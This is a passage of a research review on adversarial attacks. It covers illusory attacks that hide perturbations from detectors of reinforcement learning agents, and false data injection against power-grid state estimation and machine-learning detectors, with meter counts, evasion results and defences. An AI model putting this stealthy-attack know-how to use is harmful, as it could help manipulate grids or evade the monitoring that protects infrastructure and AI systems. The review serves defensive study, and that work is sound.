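Machine learning researchers proposed a similar standard for attacks on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs trained to choose a series of actions that earns a high numerical reward. An attacker can alter what the agent observes at each step, and most earlier studies limited the size of each alteration with a norm. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argued in *Illusory Attacks* that such attacks often produce sequences of observations that break the environment's usual dynamics, which makes the attacks easy to notice even if each alteration is small.

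An illusory attack minimizes the agent's reward while limiting the divergence between whole sequences of observations and actions. It keeps D(q‖p) below a chosen level, where q describes normal sequences and p attacked ones. Bai and colleagues used the opposite order, D(p‖q). When the false-alarm rate is fixed, which is how control rooms usually set their alarms, D(q‖p) determines how fast missed detections become rarer with more data. For a constant bias in Gaussian noise, the two orders give the same value.

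A perfect illusory attack changes observations but has zero divergence. Suppose an environment starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the first state twice as often as the second. If the attacker always lies about the first state and lies about the second half the time, the agent sees both states at their normal frequencies. The expected reward is then 1/6, so perfect concealment reduces the damage. Zero divergence is a stricter condition than consistency in the power grid, since false readings that agree with one another may still describe an improbable state.

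The paper proves less about this trade-off than Bai and colleagues did. Its theorem shows that an agent under attack faces the same learning problem as an agent in an environment whose true state is partly hidden. The hidden state can become arbitrarily large, so finding the best response is intractable in the worst case. The theorem gives no upper bound on the damage possible at a given divergence, and the evidence for illusory attacks comes mainly from simulations.

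Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A detector trained on normal sequences, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, caught nearly every conventional attack but rarely caught illusory ones. Conventional attacks did more damage when detection was ignored, but illusory attacks did the most when a detected attack counted as a failure. The researchers adjusted the permitted divergence to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so the low detection rates apply to that detector and not to every possible test. Their attacker also knew how the environment behaves and could sample the agent's decisions.

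Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They readily recognized conventional attacks, but their answers for illusory attacks did not differ significantly from those for normal videos. A study this small could easily miss a real difference, so it does not show that people cannot detect these attacks.

The definition draws on hypothesis testing and on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data, where Christian Cachin had used the same divergence in 1998. Its link with control theory is narrow. Franzmeyer and colleagues discuss one closely related control paper, by Russo and Proutiere (2022), on attacks that alter an agent's actions, but they cite neither Bai and colleagues nor the 2009 work on power grids.

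### Accuracy and robustness in classifiers

A defender can also make a system less sensitive to false inputs without having to detect them, but this often makes it less accurate on genuine ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial task.

Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability 0.95. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below for class −1. If there are 100 weak features with means of 0.2 and −0.2, their average alone identifies the class 97.7 per cent of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

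An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 cannot reverse the strong feature, but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.2 to −0.2 or back. Under this attack, a classifier that averages the weak features is right only 2.3 per cent of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is still right 95 per cent of the time. By the theorem, any classifier for this task with an ordinary accuracy of at least 99 per cent has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. The altered weak features have the same distribution as genuine ones from the other class, just as consistent false data look like genuine readings from another state of the grid.

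It is less certain that this explains the losses seen in practice. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reviews other explanations. Nakkiran suggested that classifiers that are both accurate and robust may exist but be too complex for current models. Raghunathan and colleagues found a trade-off even in a task where the best possible predictor is perfectly accurate and robust, so the trade-off cannot always be a property of the task.

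### The same cost in state estimation

Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in linear systems that change over time. A matrix L turns a series of noisy readings z into an estimate Lz of the state x. The standard risk is the average of ‖x − Lz‖². The adversarial risk is the same average after an attacker who knows the state and the noise adds the most damaging vector of length at most ε to each series of readings. A computer can find this worst case exactly and efficiently, unlike in most problems with neural networks.

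They proved that the adversarial risk exceeds the standard risk by at least

2ε E‖Lᵀ(x − Lz)‖ + ε²λ_min

and at most the same expression with λ_max in place of λ_min. Here E denotes an average, and λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The two bounds differ only in the term with ε², so they nearly agree when the attacker's budget is small. An estimator that amplifies the readings strongly has a large λ_max and can suffer a large error from a small change.

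How much an estimator must amplify its readings depends on observability. A system is observable if a series of noise-free readings determines its state, but some changes in the state may affect the readings only faintly. The observability gramian measures how strongly such changes affect the readings. For a single set of readings it is HᵀH, and for a series it adds up such terms over time. A small eigenvalue means the state can change substantially in some direction with little effect on the readings. To follow such a change, the estimator has to amplify faint signals, which an attacker can imitate with small changes to the readings.

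At the three-meter junction, the eigenvalues of HᵀH are 3 and 1. The weaker direction moves flow from one incoming line to the other and leaves the joint line unchanged. Without noise, a false change in the readings of total length 1 can shift a least-squares estimate by a length of 1 in this direction, but by only 0.58 in the stronger one. The most damaging change raises one incoming reading by 0.71 and lowers the other by the same amount. This change is consistent, because any inconsistent part would use up some of the norm budget without moving the estimate. The residual test therefore cannot detect the worst alteration of a least-squares estimate within that budget.

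For the Kalman filter, Zhang and colleagues proved that, other things being equal, the gap between the two risks must be large when all eigenvalues of the gramian are small, and that it is small when they are all large. Their simulations followed this pattern. In one system, both risks rose and the conflict between them worsened as the smallest eigenvalue fell from 1.22 to 0.58. A small neural network did no better than the linear estimators. In another simulation, where a sensor drifted, a filter designed for adversarial errors clearly beat the Kalman filter, but the Kalman filter remained the most accurate under ordinary noise.

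The relation has limits. If a sensor is almost insensitive to the state, a Kalman filter gives its readings little weight and relies mostly on the prior estimate. The resulting estimate is poor but hard to manipulate. More sensor noise can have a similar effect, and Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes lowers their upper bound on the gap.

In both fields, accuracy conflicts with robustness because the most accurate method relies on many faint signals. Engineers can calculate from a system's equations where those signals are weak, but nobody can do the same for natural images. Engineers can also use better sensors to improve accuracy and robustness together. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to controllers. How much performance a controller gives up for robustness depends on controllability,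 meaning how easily inputs can steer the state. In the paper's simulations, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse.

Both papers use control theory to analyse an idea from machine learning, optimizing against worst-case changes. The 2021 paper cites no work on false data injection, although it studies false sensor readings. Its attacker is also limited by the norm of the changes, instead of being limited to a few compromised meters.

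### Many small changes or a few large ones

Bayraktar and Lai (2019) compared these two kinds of attacker in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*. Classical robust statistics protects an estimate against a small share of outliers, which may be arbitrarily wrong. Bayraktar and Lai added an attacker who sees all the data and can change every value, within a limit on the average size of the changes. They measured the largest error this attacker can cause per unit of change as the changes become very small.

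The values 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 have a mean and median of 60. If a faulty value of 1,062 replaces the 62, the mean rises by 200 and the median stays the same. But an attacker can raise the median by 1 by changing the 60 to 61, for a total squared change of 1. Raising the mean by 1 takes a total squared change of at least 5. The median therefore resists outliers better than the mean does, but is easier to shift with small deliberate changes.

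Bayraktar and Lai proved that, for estimating the centre and spread of a symmetric distribution, the estimator least sensitive to small changes has no limit on its sensitivity to outliers. They also derived the best compromise for any chosen limit on the influence of outliers. Their results suggest that methods that minimize absolute residuals, which generalize the median, may be more exposed to small changes in every reading, but they do not prove this for a power grid.

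Their simulations of linear regression suggest the opposite. Three outlier-resistant methods were also less sensitive to small adversarial changes than least squares. Merrill and Schweppe published one of these methods in 1971. However, the simulated attacker could also change the explanatory variables, which correspond to H, whereas a grid attacker who falsifies only meter readings cannot change H.

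The paper combines research on adversarial examples with a method from one of the founders of power-grid state estimation, but it treats the method purely as statistics and does not discuss attacks on grids.

### Adversarial learning as a control problem

In 2018 Zhu proposed a more general link between the fields by describing attacks on learning systems as optimal control problems. In optimal control, an engineer chooses a series of inputs that steer a system to a desired state with the lowest total penalty. In poisoning, the attacker takes the engineer's role, the state is the model, each training example is an input, and the learning algorithm determines how the model changes. One part of the penalty measures the effort or conspicuousness of the attack, and another measures how far the final model is from what the attacker wants.

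This approach is most useful for attacks that take many steps, such as altering the rewards of an agent while it learns. Altering a single image is a one-step problem, for which control theory has few ready-made methods. Zhu also warned that the dynamics of learning systems are usually complicated and often unknown to the attacker, and that the approach mostly leaves out how a defender would respond. Zhu suggested defending the learner by limiting the attacker's controllability over it, but gave no method for doing so.

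There is little evidence that later work built on these proposals. Franzmeyer and colleagues treat the attacker as a controller acting over many steps and find its strategy with reinforcement learning, an approach Zhu had recommended when the dynamics are unknown. Zhang and colleagues calculate the worst-case change to an estimator's readings. Neither paper cites Zhu, or Bayraktar and Lai.

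## Simulated attacks on power grids: access needed and physical effects

The proofs establish when false readings leave the residual unchanged, but not how many meters an attacker would need in a typical network or whether a wrong estimate would damage anything. Researchers have studied both questions mostly in simulation.

### How many meters the first simulations required

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test networks with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 nodes. The four smaller ones represent parts of American Electric Power's system in the early 1960s, and an engineering task force developed the largest in 1993. Each network had a meter at every node, measuring the power entering or leaving there, and one at each end of every line. The estimator used the DC model, and the attacker knew H exactly. An attack counted as successful if the attacker could find a consistent alteration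 that changed only the readings of meters they controlled.

In one set of simulations, the attacker controlled meters picked at random. An attacker with 30 per cent of the meters succeeded in about 60 per cent of trials on the 300-node network but only about 10 per cent on the 118-node network. Success became almost certain with 40 per cent of the meters on the larger network and 60 per cent on the smaller one. Falsifying one particular state variable was harder. On both networks, the attacker needed about 70 per cent of the meters to succeed in more than 60 per cent of trials. Liu and colleagues concluded that an attacker who controls random meters needs 30 to 70 per cent of all the meters in a network for a reasonable chance of success.

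An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. On all five networks, four meters were enough to falsify some part of the state. To change one given state variable and leave the others unchanged, the attacker needed a median of about ten meters, and fewer than 40 for any variable in the 300-node network. Changing ten variables at once took between 55 and 140 of that network's 1,122 meters.

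These numbers are low because most nodes in a power network have lines to only a few others. A false voltage angle at one node affects only the readings at that node, at its neighbours and on the lines connecting it to them. For a node with a single line, that means four readings, one at each of the two nodes and one at each end of the line. For a node with three neighbours, it means ten. Adding distant nodes does not change these counts, so four meters were enough in a network of 9 nodes and in one of 300.

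Four meters is the minimum for the easiest target, and that target may not be worth attacking because the false data only move some apparent supply or demand from one end of a line to the other. Also, the only nodes with a single line in the nine-node network are generators. Later studies assume that the control room knows what each generator produces, which would give it separate evidence against the false reading.

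Liu and colleagues described the attacks as practical and easy to launch for anyone who has the network configuration and can alter the readings. The calculations took less than 20 seconds even in the slowest cases. But the simulations assume that the attacker already has this information and access, which the paper describes as difficult to obtain. The simulations also stop at the state estimate, and Liu and colleagues note that the actual impact depends on how the control room uses it.

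### How a wrong estimate could overload a line

A wrong estimate can cause physical harm by misleading the program that dispatches generators. Because the control room knows the generators' output, consistent false data mostly make demand appear to shift between locations without changing the total. Researchers call this load redistribution.

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 units connects a western and an eastern town, each with its own power station, and the western station is cheaper to run. The western town uses 50 units and the eastern town 130. The cheapest safe dispatch produces 150 in the west and 30 in the east, and the line carries 100. If false data make 10 units of eastern demand appear in the west, the estimated flow on the line falls to 90. The dispatch program then shifts 10 units of production from east to west to use the spare capacity. The control room's estimate of the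 flow is now 100, but the real flow is 110.

Liang and colleagues looked for the worst attack of this kind on a 24-node test network. They limited how many state variables the attacker could change and how far apparent demand could move, since operators would notice a large shift. They designed the attacks with the DC model, then tested them with AC estimation and dispatch. Moderate shifts in apparent demand were enough to overload lines. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found overloads on the 118-node network and on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) also describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which load redistribution could force operators to disconnect customers.

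### How it could change prices

Other studies predicted changes in electricity prices. *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market* (2012) simulated a five-node network in which an attacker could push prices in a chosen direction. Jia, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price*, explained when this is possible. In their market model, real-time prices depend on which lines the control room believes are at their limits, so false data affect prices only if they change which lines those are. If a line with a limit of 100 carries 90, a false estimate of 95 leaves every price unchanged, but an estimate of 100 marks the line as congested and changes prices at many nodes.

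In Jia and colleagues' simulations of 14-node and 118-node networks, false data prepared without knowledge of the current readings had little effect on electricity prices, while data adapted to those readings had more. The worst false meter readings changed prices substantially in the smaller network but had less influence in larger networks with the same level of redundancy. False breaker positions changed prices much more, especially in the larger network. An AC estimator could reduce the effect of false readings designed with the DC model.

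### A test with realistic contingency analysis

Most of these studies used a simplified dispatch program that keeps each line within its limit when every component is in service. Large grids usually follow a stricter rule, N-1 reliability, which requires all flows to stay within limits even after the loss of any one component. Their dispatch programs therefore add a constraint for each dangerous outage that contingency analysis finds.

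Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested what difference this makes in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*. They used a synthetic grid laid out over Texas, with 2,000 nodes, 3,210 lines and transformers, and 432 generators. Their software ran state estimation, contingency analysis and dispatch in sequence, as a control room would. The dispatch program also accounted for reserves and how fast generators can change their output.

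The researchers began with an attacker who knew the whole network, the loads and the generators' costs, but expected dispatch to follow the simplified program. The attacker targeted the most heavily loaded component, a transformer carrying 77 per cent of its rated power at peak demand, and predicted an overload for every size of attack tried. In the simulation, the flow through the transformer did not change. The simplified program would have loaded the transformer to its limit, so a false drop in its flow would have led the program to send more power through it. In the realistic program, the transformer was not at a limit in normal operation or after any outage, so the false data did not change the dispatch. The researchers saw similar results for the five most heavily loaded components.

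Black-box attackers in machine learning face a similar risk when they rely on a substitute model. Here the attacker had an accurate model of the grid but a poor model of how the control room would respond.

Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control room's programs, including the reserve policy and the criteria for adding constraints. They said this might be impractical but was useful as a worst case. Contingency analysis had listed 25 components whose flow would exceed 90 per cent of the short-term limit after a particular outage, and the attacker targeted each in turn. The attacks caused overloads in 8 of the 25 cases, but only if that outage actually happened. With everything in service, the researchers found no overload on the five most heavily loaded components, even when they let apparent demand at each node change by up to 90 per cent.

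The earlier example shows why an outage is necessary. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100, replace the single line between the towns. If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so N-1 reliability limits the pair to a total of 100. The same false data raise the real total to 110. Each line then carries 55, well below its limit, but if one fails, the other carries all 110, overloading it.

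Most of the overloads in the Texas simulations were below 10 per cent, and the largest was about 12 per cent. Chu and colleagues point out that a line takes time to heat up under such an overload, so operators might restore the failed component first. The attacker would have to disable that component or wait for it to fail by chance. They add that an attacker able to disable components could cut several lines and would not need false data.

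To cause a physical effect in this grid, the attacker also had to control hundreds of meters, although four may be enough to mislead the estimator somewhere. In one case, where apparent demand could change by at most 10 per cent at any node, the attacker had to falsify the state at 250 nodes. Hiding this required control of the meters in an area of more than 800 nodes, almost half the grid. Allowing larger changes in apparent demand reduced the area but made the attack easier to notice.

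One of the attacks removed the grid's safety margin without the operators' knowledge. Their contingency analysis showed no violations, even though a single outage could have overloaded the target and the attack had caused four more violations elsewhere. N-1 reliability is meant to protect against such chance failures, but operators would have no reason to restore a margin they did not know was gone.

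The group's papers differ in emphasis. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, used the same grid and stressed that intelligent attacks can cause overloads after an outage, while the 2020 paper stressed how hard this is. Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021), in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*, reproduced the 2020 findings in a fuller simulation of a control room, built with two companies that make software for the industry. They pointed out that the protection is a by-product of rules meant for equipment failures. No other group appears to have repeated the Texas test or published a rebuttal.

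Predictions based on simplified dispatch can fail, as they did on the synthetic Texas grid, but a single grid is not enough to establish that they fail everywhere. Nothing in that grid was running above 90 per cent of its limit before the attack. In a grid where some lines regularly run close to their normal limits, a smaller error might cause an overload with everything in service.

The test also doesn't settle whether false data can change prices. Jia and colleagues deliberately left contingency limits out of their market model, so its figures may not hold under realistic dispatch. But those limits also influence prices, so false data might change what people pay without overloading anything.

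### Attackers without a model of the grid

Liu's attackers knew H, and Chu's knew much more. Other researchers have studied "blind" attacks, in which the attacker has only a record of past meter readings. This record contains information about the network because genuine readings stay close to the measurement manifold.

Lakshminarayana, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids*, found that earlier blind attacks performed poorly when the attacker had only a short record of meter readings. Their own attack passed the residual test with high probability in simulations with short records, but there was a trade-off between this probability and the number of meters the attacker had to change.

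Xiao and Weng reported similar limits for the AC model, in simulations of networks with 14 to 200 nodes. Their attacker used general power-flow equations but not the details of the network. Every method they tested set off more alarms when the record was cut from 1,440 sets of readings to 144. Larger alterations also set off more alarms. As the size of the alteration grew thirtyfold, the share that passed the residual test fell from 97.0 to 92.4 per cent, which is still high given that about 95 per cent of genuine readings should pass. Limited access mattered more. On the 14-node network, the pass rate fell gradually as the attacker lost meters, then dropped sharply below a certain number.

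Two papers from 2026 use loops in the network to explain what a blind attacker has to learn. In the DC model, the differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines sum to zero. Each flow is proportional to such a difference, so the flows around a loop have to satisfy an equation whose coefficients are the line constants. If the meters measure only line flows, these equations are the only checks available to a residual test, so a network without loops would have none. The 118-node network has 186 lines and 69 independent loops, which give 69 checks.

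*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the loops to detect attacks. A blind attacker learns the equations only approximately, whereas an operator knows which lines form loops and can estimate the coefficients more accurately. The paper measures detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked readings that cause an alarm. Against four kinds of blind attack, the detector scored only 44 to 50 per cent on the 14-node network, which has seven independent loops, but 92 to 96 per cent on the 30-node network and at least 99.5 per cent on the 118-node network.

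Some of these attacks may have been easy to detect. On the 118-node network, even the ordinary residual test scored between 66 and 75 per cent. The paper's own attack, as printed in its equations, shifts the readings at a right angle to the measurement manifold, so the full change appears in the residual. But the other three attacks came from earlier papers, and the loop detector scored about as well against them.

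Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, asked how much a blind attacker must know. They proved that, in the DC model with a meter on every line, knowing all consistent alterations is equivalent to knowing the network's loops and the relative sizes of the line constants within them. The attacker does not need the constants' absolute values or any information about lines outside the loops. Networks with different layouts but the same loops are interchangeable for this purpose.

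The theorem concerns the complete set of consistent alterations, so it does not set a minimum requirement for a single successful attack. For example, if a line belongs to no loop, an attacker can falsify its flow without knowing any line constants or contradicting any other flow reading. The theorem leaves out meters at the nodes, which would provide further checks.

The paper's simulations compared the loop equations estimated from recorded readings with the true ones. On the 118-node network, the match stayed above 99 per cent until the noise reached about 6 per cent of a typical reading, then fell to about 91 per cent at 10 per cent noise. Four earlier methods reached 84 to 88 per cent at that noise level. In tests on all four networks, attacks based on readings alone set off more alarms as the change in the estimated state grew. Attackers who also knew the topology could make larger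 changes while still passing nearly as often as genuine readings. Keeping the topology secret therefore has some value even if an attacker already has past readings.

Blind attacks are harder to analyse in the AC model, where the loop equations are nonlinear. Li and colleagues give the attacker the topology in their AC simulations because they found no practical way to recover the loops from readings alone. Their paper calls this recovery almost impossible in one passage and an open problem in the conclusion, but does not prove it impossible. Xiao and Weng's high pass rates do not settle whether it can be done, because an attacker may find some alterations that pass the residual test without learning every such alteration.

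A pass rate is also weak evidence of harm, since a tiny change can pass easily and achieve nothing. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) warns that evasion alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength, and that studies can overstate an attack's reach if they ignore limits on access. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* reports pass rates alongside the change in the estimated state, but it does not calculate how that change would affect dispatch or the physical grid.

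### Simulated readings and real ones

The 2026 studies of blind attacks all use synthetic readings. Xiao and Weng varied the loads according to real demand data from a utility in Pittsburgh, as did the paper on loop detection, but both calculated the meter readings with a power-flow program and added random noise. Synthetic readings work well for checking a theorem or comparing methods under identical conditions, because the true state and network are known exactly.

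Records from a working grid are messier than simulated ones. Meters drift or fail, readings arrive at slightly different times, and maintenance changes the topology from day to day. An attacker who learned from a record spanning several configurations would be mixing readings from different networks. This should make blind attacks harder than in simulations. But operators also work with imperfect models, and if they raise their alarm thresholds to avoid false alarms, inaccurate false data are more likely to pass. Simulations that generate readings from the same equations as the estimator cannot show which effect is larger.

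The three 2026 studies that report detailed limits on blind attacks are also not independent of one another, because Xiao and Weng co-wrote both papers on loops.

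## Simulated attacks on learned detectors of false data

The simulated attackers described so far only had to get past the residual test. Researchers have since trained detectors on evidence that this test does not use: which states a grid is usually in, how its readings change over time, and which parts of the network vary together. These learned detectors are classifiers, so they can have adversarial examples. An attacker who faces both defences needs false readings that agree with one another and that the detector labels as normal.

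### What past readings can reveal

Because consistent false data match a possible state of the grid, a detector can only estimate how likely that state is.

Suppose the records for the three-meter junction show that the second flow is always close to two thirds of the first. False readings of 70, 40 and 110 pass the residual test, but the second flow is only 57 per cent of the first. If the first flow has never changed by more than 2 from one set of readings to the next, a jump from 60 to 70 is also suspicious, even if both values are common.

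An attacker can avoid both signs only by falsifying all three meters instead of two, which keeps the usual ratio, and by spreading the change over at least five sets of readings, which avoids a sudden jump. A large network has many regularities of this kind, and an attacker who controls only a few meters may be unable to preserve them all.

Even a perfect detector cannot reliably catch false data that describe an ordinary state for the time of day and reach that state at an ordinary pace. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* gives the example of an attacker who replaces the current readings with old ones. Some statistical detectors miss this because the old readings have the same distribution as normal data.

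A missed attack is an adversarial example by Stutz and colleagues' standard only if a better detector could have caught it, as when a detector accepts a highly improbable state. Even the best possible detector would accept a false state that is as likely as the true one.

### How researchers train the detectors

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, credit Ozay and colleagues with the first use of machine learning to detect false data injection, in 2016. That work compared standard classifiers, including the nearest-neighbour method and the support vector machine. The nearest-neighbour method labels a set of readings according to the most similar examples. The support vector machine places the boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible.

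Supervised classifiers like these learn from examples labelled normal or false. Real attacks are too rare to provide enough examples, so researchers usually simulate both classes. Li and colleagues used a power-flow program to calculate 30,000 sets of line flows for the 118-node network. They added consistent false data to half of them and labelled that half false. They kept the false data to an average of about 5 per cent of the total size of the readings, because larger alterations are easier to recognize.

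Other detectors need few labels or none. Semi-supervised methods combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct readings, can learn from normal data alone. Recurrent networks keep information from earlier readings, so they can detect an unusual sequence even if each set of readings looks normal on its own.

Graph neural networks combine the readings at each node with those of its neighbours, following the layout of the grid. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) explains that ordinary deep networks do not account for this layout, and that an alarm is of limited use if operators cannot tell which locations are compromised. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of graph-based methods in power systems, describes a graph detector that outperformed earlier ones on networks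 of 14, 118 and 300 nodes. Its computing time grew only in proportion to network size. Another detector in the review could locate an attack with incomplete information about the topology.

### How good the claimed accuracy is

In the 2020 survey, reported detection rates ranged from 85 to 99 per cent for support vector machines and from 90 to 99 per cent for deep networks. One recurrent network reached 99 per cent on a 30-node grid. Another, trained on more than 200,000 samples, reached 93 per cent on grids of 118 and 300 nodes.

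The survey does not name a best method because the tests differed too much. Some papers covered hundreds of attack scenarios on several grids, while others used a single small data set. Ozay and colleagues did not test their detectors on stealthy attacks. Most studies used randomly generated false data, whereas a skilled attacker would choose the false data deliberately. A detector may therefore have learned to recognize little beyond the simulation's random attacks.

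Randomly dividing data into training and test sets can also make a detector look more accurate than it is, because successive readings from a grid are nearly alike and near-copies can end up in both sets. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) evaluates detectors on several testbeds and controls for this leakage of test information into training.

A highly accurate detector can also raise many false alarms. Researchers often use equal numbers of normal and false samples, but in a control room nearly all readings are genuine. With one estimate a minute, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine readings raises about 14 false alarms a day. If the grid suffered one hour-long attack a year, only about one alarm in 90 would be real, even if the detector caught 99 per cent of the false readings.

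### Adversarial examples against the detectors

In 2018, Chen, Tan and Deka studied whether classifiers and sequence models used in power systems were vulnerable to adversarial examples. The 2020 survey reported that adversarial examples could also lower the accuracy of support vector machines, and that few researchers had addressed the problem.

In *ConAML*, Li and colleagues tested a neural-network detector on a 39-node grid with 46 line-flow readings. The detector was 98.3 per cent accurate overall before the attack. The simulated attackers controlled 10, 13 or 15 meters and always had to keep the false readings consistent. Some had access to the detector, while others trained a substitute on similar data. Some could see every reading, while others saw only those from the meters they controlled. The table gives the share of false readings that the detector still caught.

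| What the attacker had | 10 meters | 13 meters | 15 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings and the detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All readings and a substitute detector | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| Own meters' readings and the detector | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Own meters' readings and a substitute detector | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

Attackers usually did better with access to the detector, but they also did well without it. The figures are too irregular for finer comparisons. With 13 meters, for example, attackers with a substitute detector did far better when they saw only their own readings than when they saw all of them. The calculations for the least informed attackers took about 0.2 seconds or less, while traditional control systems collect new readings every two to four seconds.

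These attackers could alter the readings in only a few ways, because the false readings had to remain consistent with the grid model. The DC model of this grid has 38 state variables, so 46 readings provide eight independent checks. An attacker with ten meters is guaranteed only two independent ways to alter the readings without affecting the residual, and one with 15 meters is guaranteed seven. By comparison, an attacker who could change any pixel of a 46-pixel image would have 46. The attacks succeeded despite this restriction, which suggests that the detector was easy to mislead.

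Studies need to include the residual test, as a comparison with an earlier method shows. Erba and colleagues used an autoencoder to make altered readings look physically plausible. In *ConAML*'s simulations, the learned detector caught none of the readings this method produced, but more than 90 per cent of them broke the grid's physical constraints, so the residual test would have removed them. If only the learned detector had been tested, every reading would have counted as a successful attack.

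Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector for a water-treatment plant. The plant's physical constraints included inequalities, such as the rule that flow at one meter cannot exceed flow at a meter upstream. The detector's overall accuracy was 97.2 per cent, but it caught only 1 to 2 per cent of the false readings after the least informed attackers had altered them within these constraints.

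In a 2021 paper, Li and colleagues simulated a stronger attacker on the 118-node network who knew both H and the detector. Before the attack, the detector was 98.9 per cent accurate and caught 98.6 per cent of false readings. During the attack, it caught between 1 and 19 per cent, depending on the attack's settings and on whether the attacker controlled 75, 80, 85 or 90 meters.

These numbers of meters come from the 2009 theorem. The network has 186 line-flow readings and 117 state variables, so a consistent alteration is certain to exist only if the attacker controls at least 70 meters. Controlling 75 meters guarantees six independent consistent alterations, and controlling 90 guarantees 21. The results therefore describe attackers who control 40 to 48 per cent of the meters, far more than the four that can be enough to mislead the estimator at some point in the network.

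*Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) reported that an attacker who controlled about 4 per cent of the meters could considerably reduce a detector's accuracy. However, a random set of so few meters may allow no consistent alteration. The paper also does not mention consistency when describing its three methods of generating false data, so the residual test might have caught some of these attacks.

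Detectors that locate an attack are also vulnerable. *LESSON* (2024) extended adversarial false data to detectors that label each location separately, again in the DC model. The paper suggests that AC state estimation probably has similar flaws but leaves this for later work. For graph detectors, *Graph Machine Learning* lists robustness as an open challenge and calls for tests against attackers who adapt to the detector.

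### Adversarial training and other borrowed defences

Li and colleagues tried three defences from image research on their 118-node detector, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first to make it less sensitive to small changes. The distilled detectors caught between 0.4 and 58 per cent of false readings under attack. Distillation is designed for attackers who must keep their changes small, but in a grid, large changes can also be consistent.

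Li and colleagues also trained a separate network to tell adversarial readings from ordinary false ones, but the training did not converge. The network had little difference to detect, because both kinds of reading consist of genuine data plus a consistent alteration. In image research, such detectors rely on adversarial images having a different distribution from normal ones.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data, worked better. The retrained detector caught 43 to 69 per cent of false readings when the attacker controlled 80 or more meters, but at most 15 per cent when the attacker controlled 75. Without an attack, its overall accuracy was 96.5 per cent. Training took about 650 seconds instead of 10, because each new example had to satisfy the grid's equations. Li and colleagues attacked the retrained network itself, so the detection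 rates apply to an attacker who knew the defence.

Some of the false data that the detector still missed after retraining were much larger than before. With 90 meters, successful alterations had a length of up to 178 in the units of the simulation against the original detector, and up to 1,496 against the retrained one. These large alterations more likely succeeded because the network had large blind spots far from its training examples than because the false states looked too ordinary to question.

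### Random padding

Li and colleagues then proposed their own defence, random padding, which places zeros before and after the readings in a new random arrangement each time. They train the detector to work with all the arrangements. An attacker cannot know which one the detector will use for the next set of readings.

If a false set of readings could fool the detector in only one arrangement, the detection rate would be

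1 − 1/(P − m + 1),

where m is the number of readings and P is the length of the padded input. Ten added zeros allow 11 arrangements, which gives a rate of 91 per cent. The simulations did not follow this formula exactly, because some alterations worked in several arrangements. Padding nevertheless raised detection under attack considerably, while accuracy on ordinary data fell only to about 96 per cent.

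Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could design false data that works in many arrangements at once. They expected this to take more effort and weaken the attack, but did not test it. The omission matters because their defence was based on randomized defences for image classifiers, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken one of those in 2018 with an attack that accounted for the randomness.

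In 2023, Riya and colleagues extended padding to grids of 14 to 300 nodes and trained on several padded copies of each sample. They chose their attacks for their subtlety and aimed none at the padding. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, replaces the zeros in the padding with realistic values, drawn from the statistical distributions of the readings that matter least to the detector. It compares the defences on the same four grids. The table gives the share of adversarial readings that each version of the detector caught.

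| Defence | 14 nodes | 30 nodes | 118 nodes | 300 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Distillation | 45.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Padding with zeros | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Padding with realistic values | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

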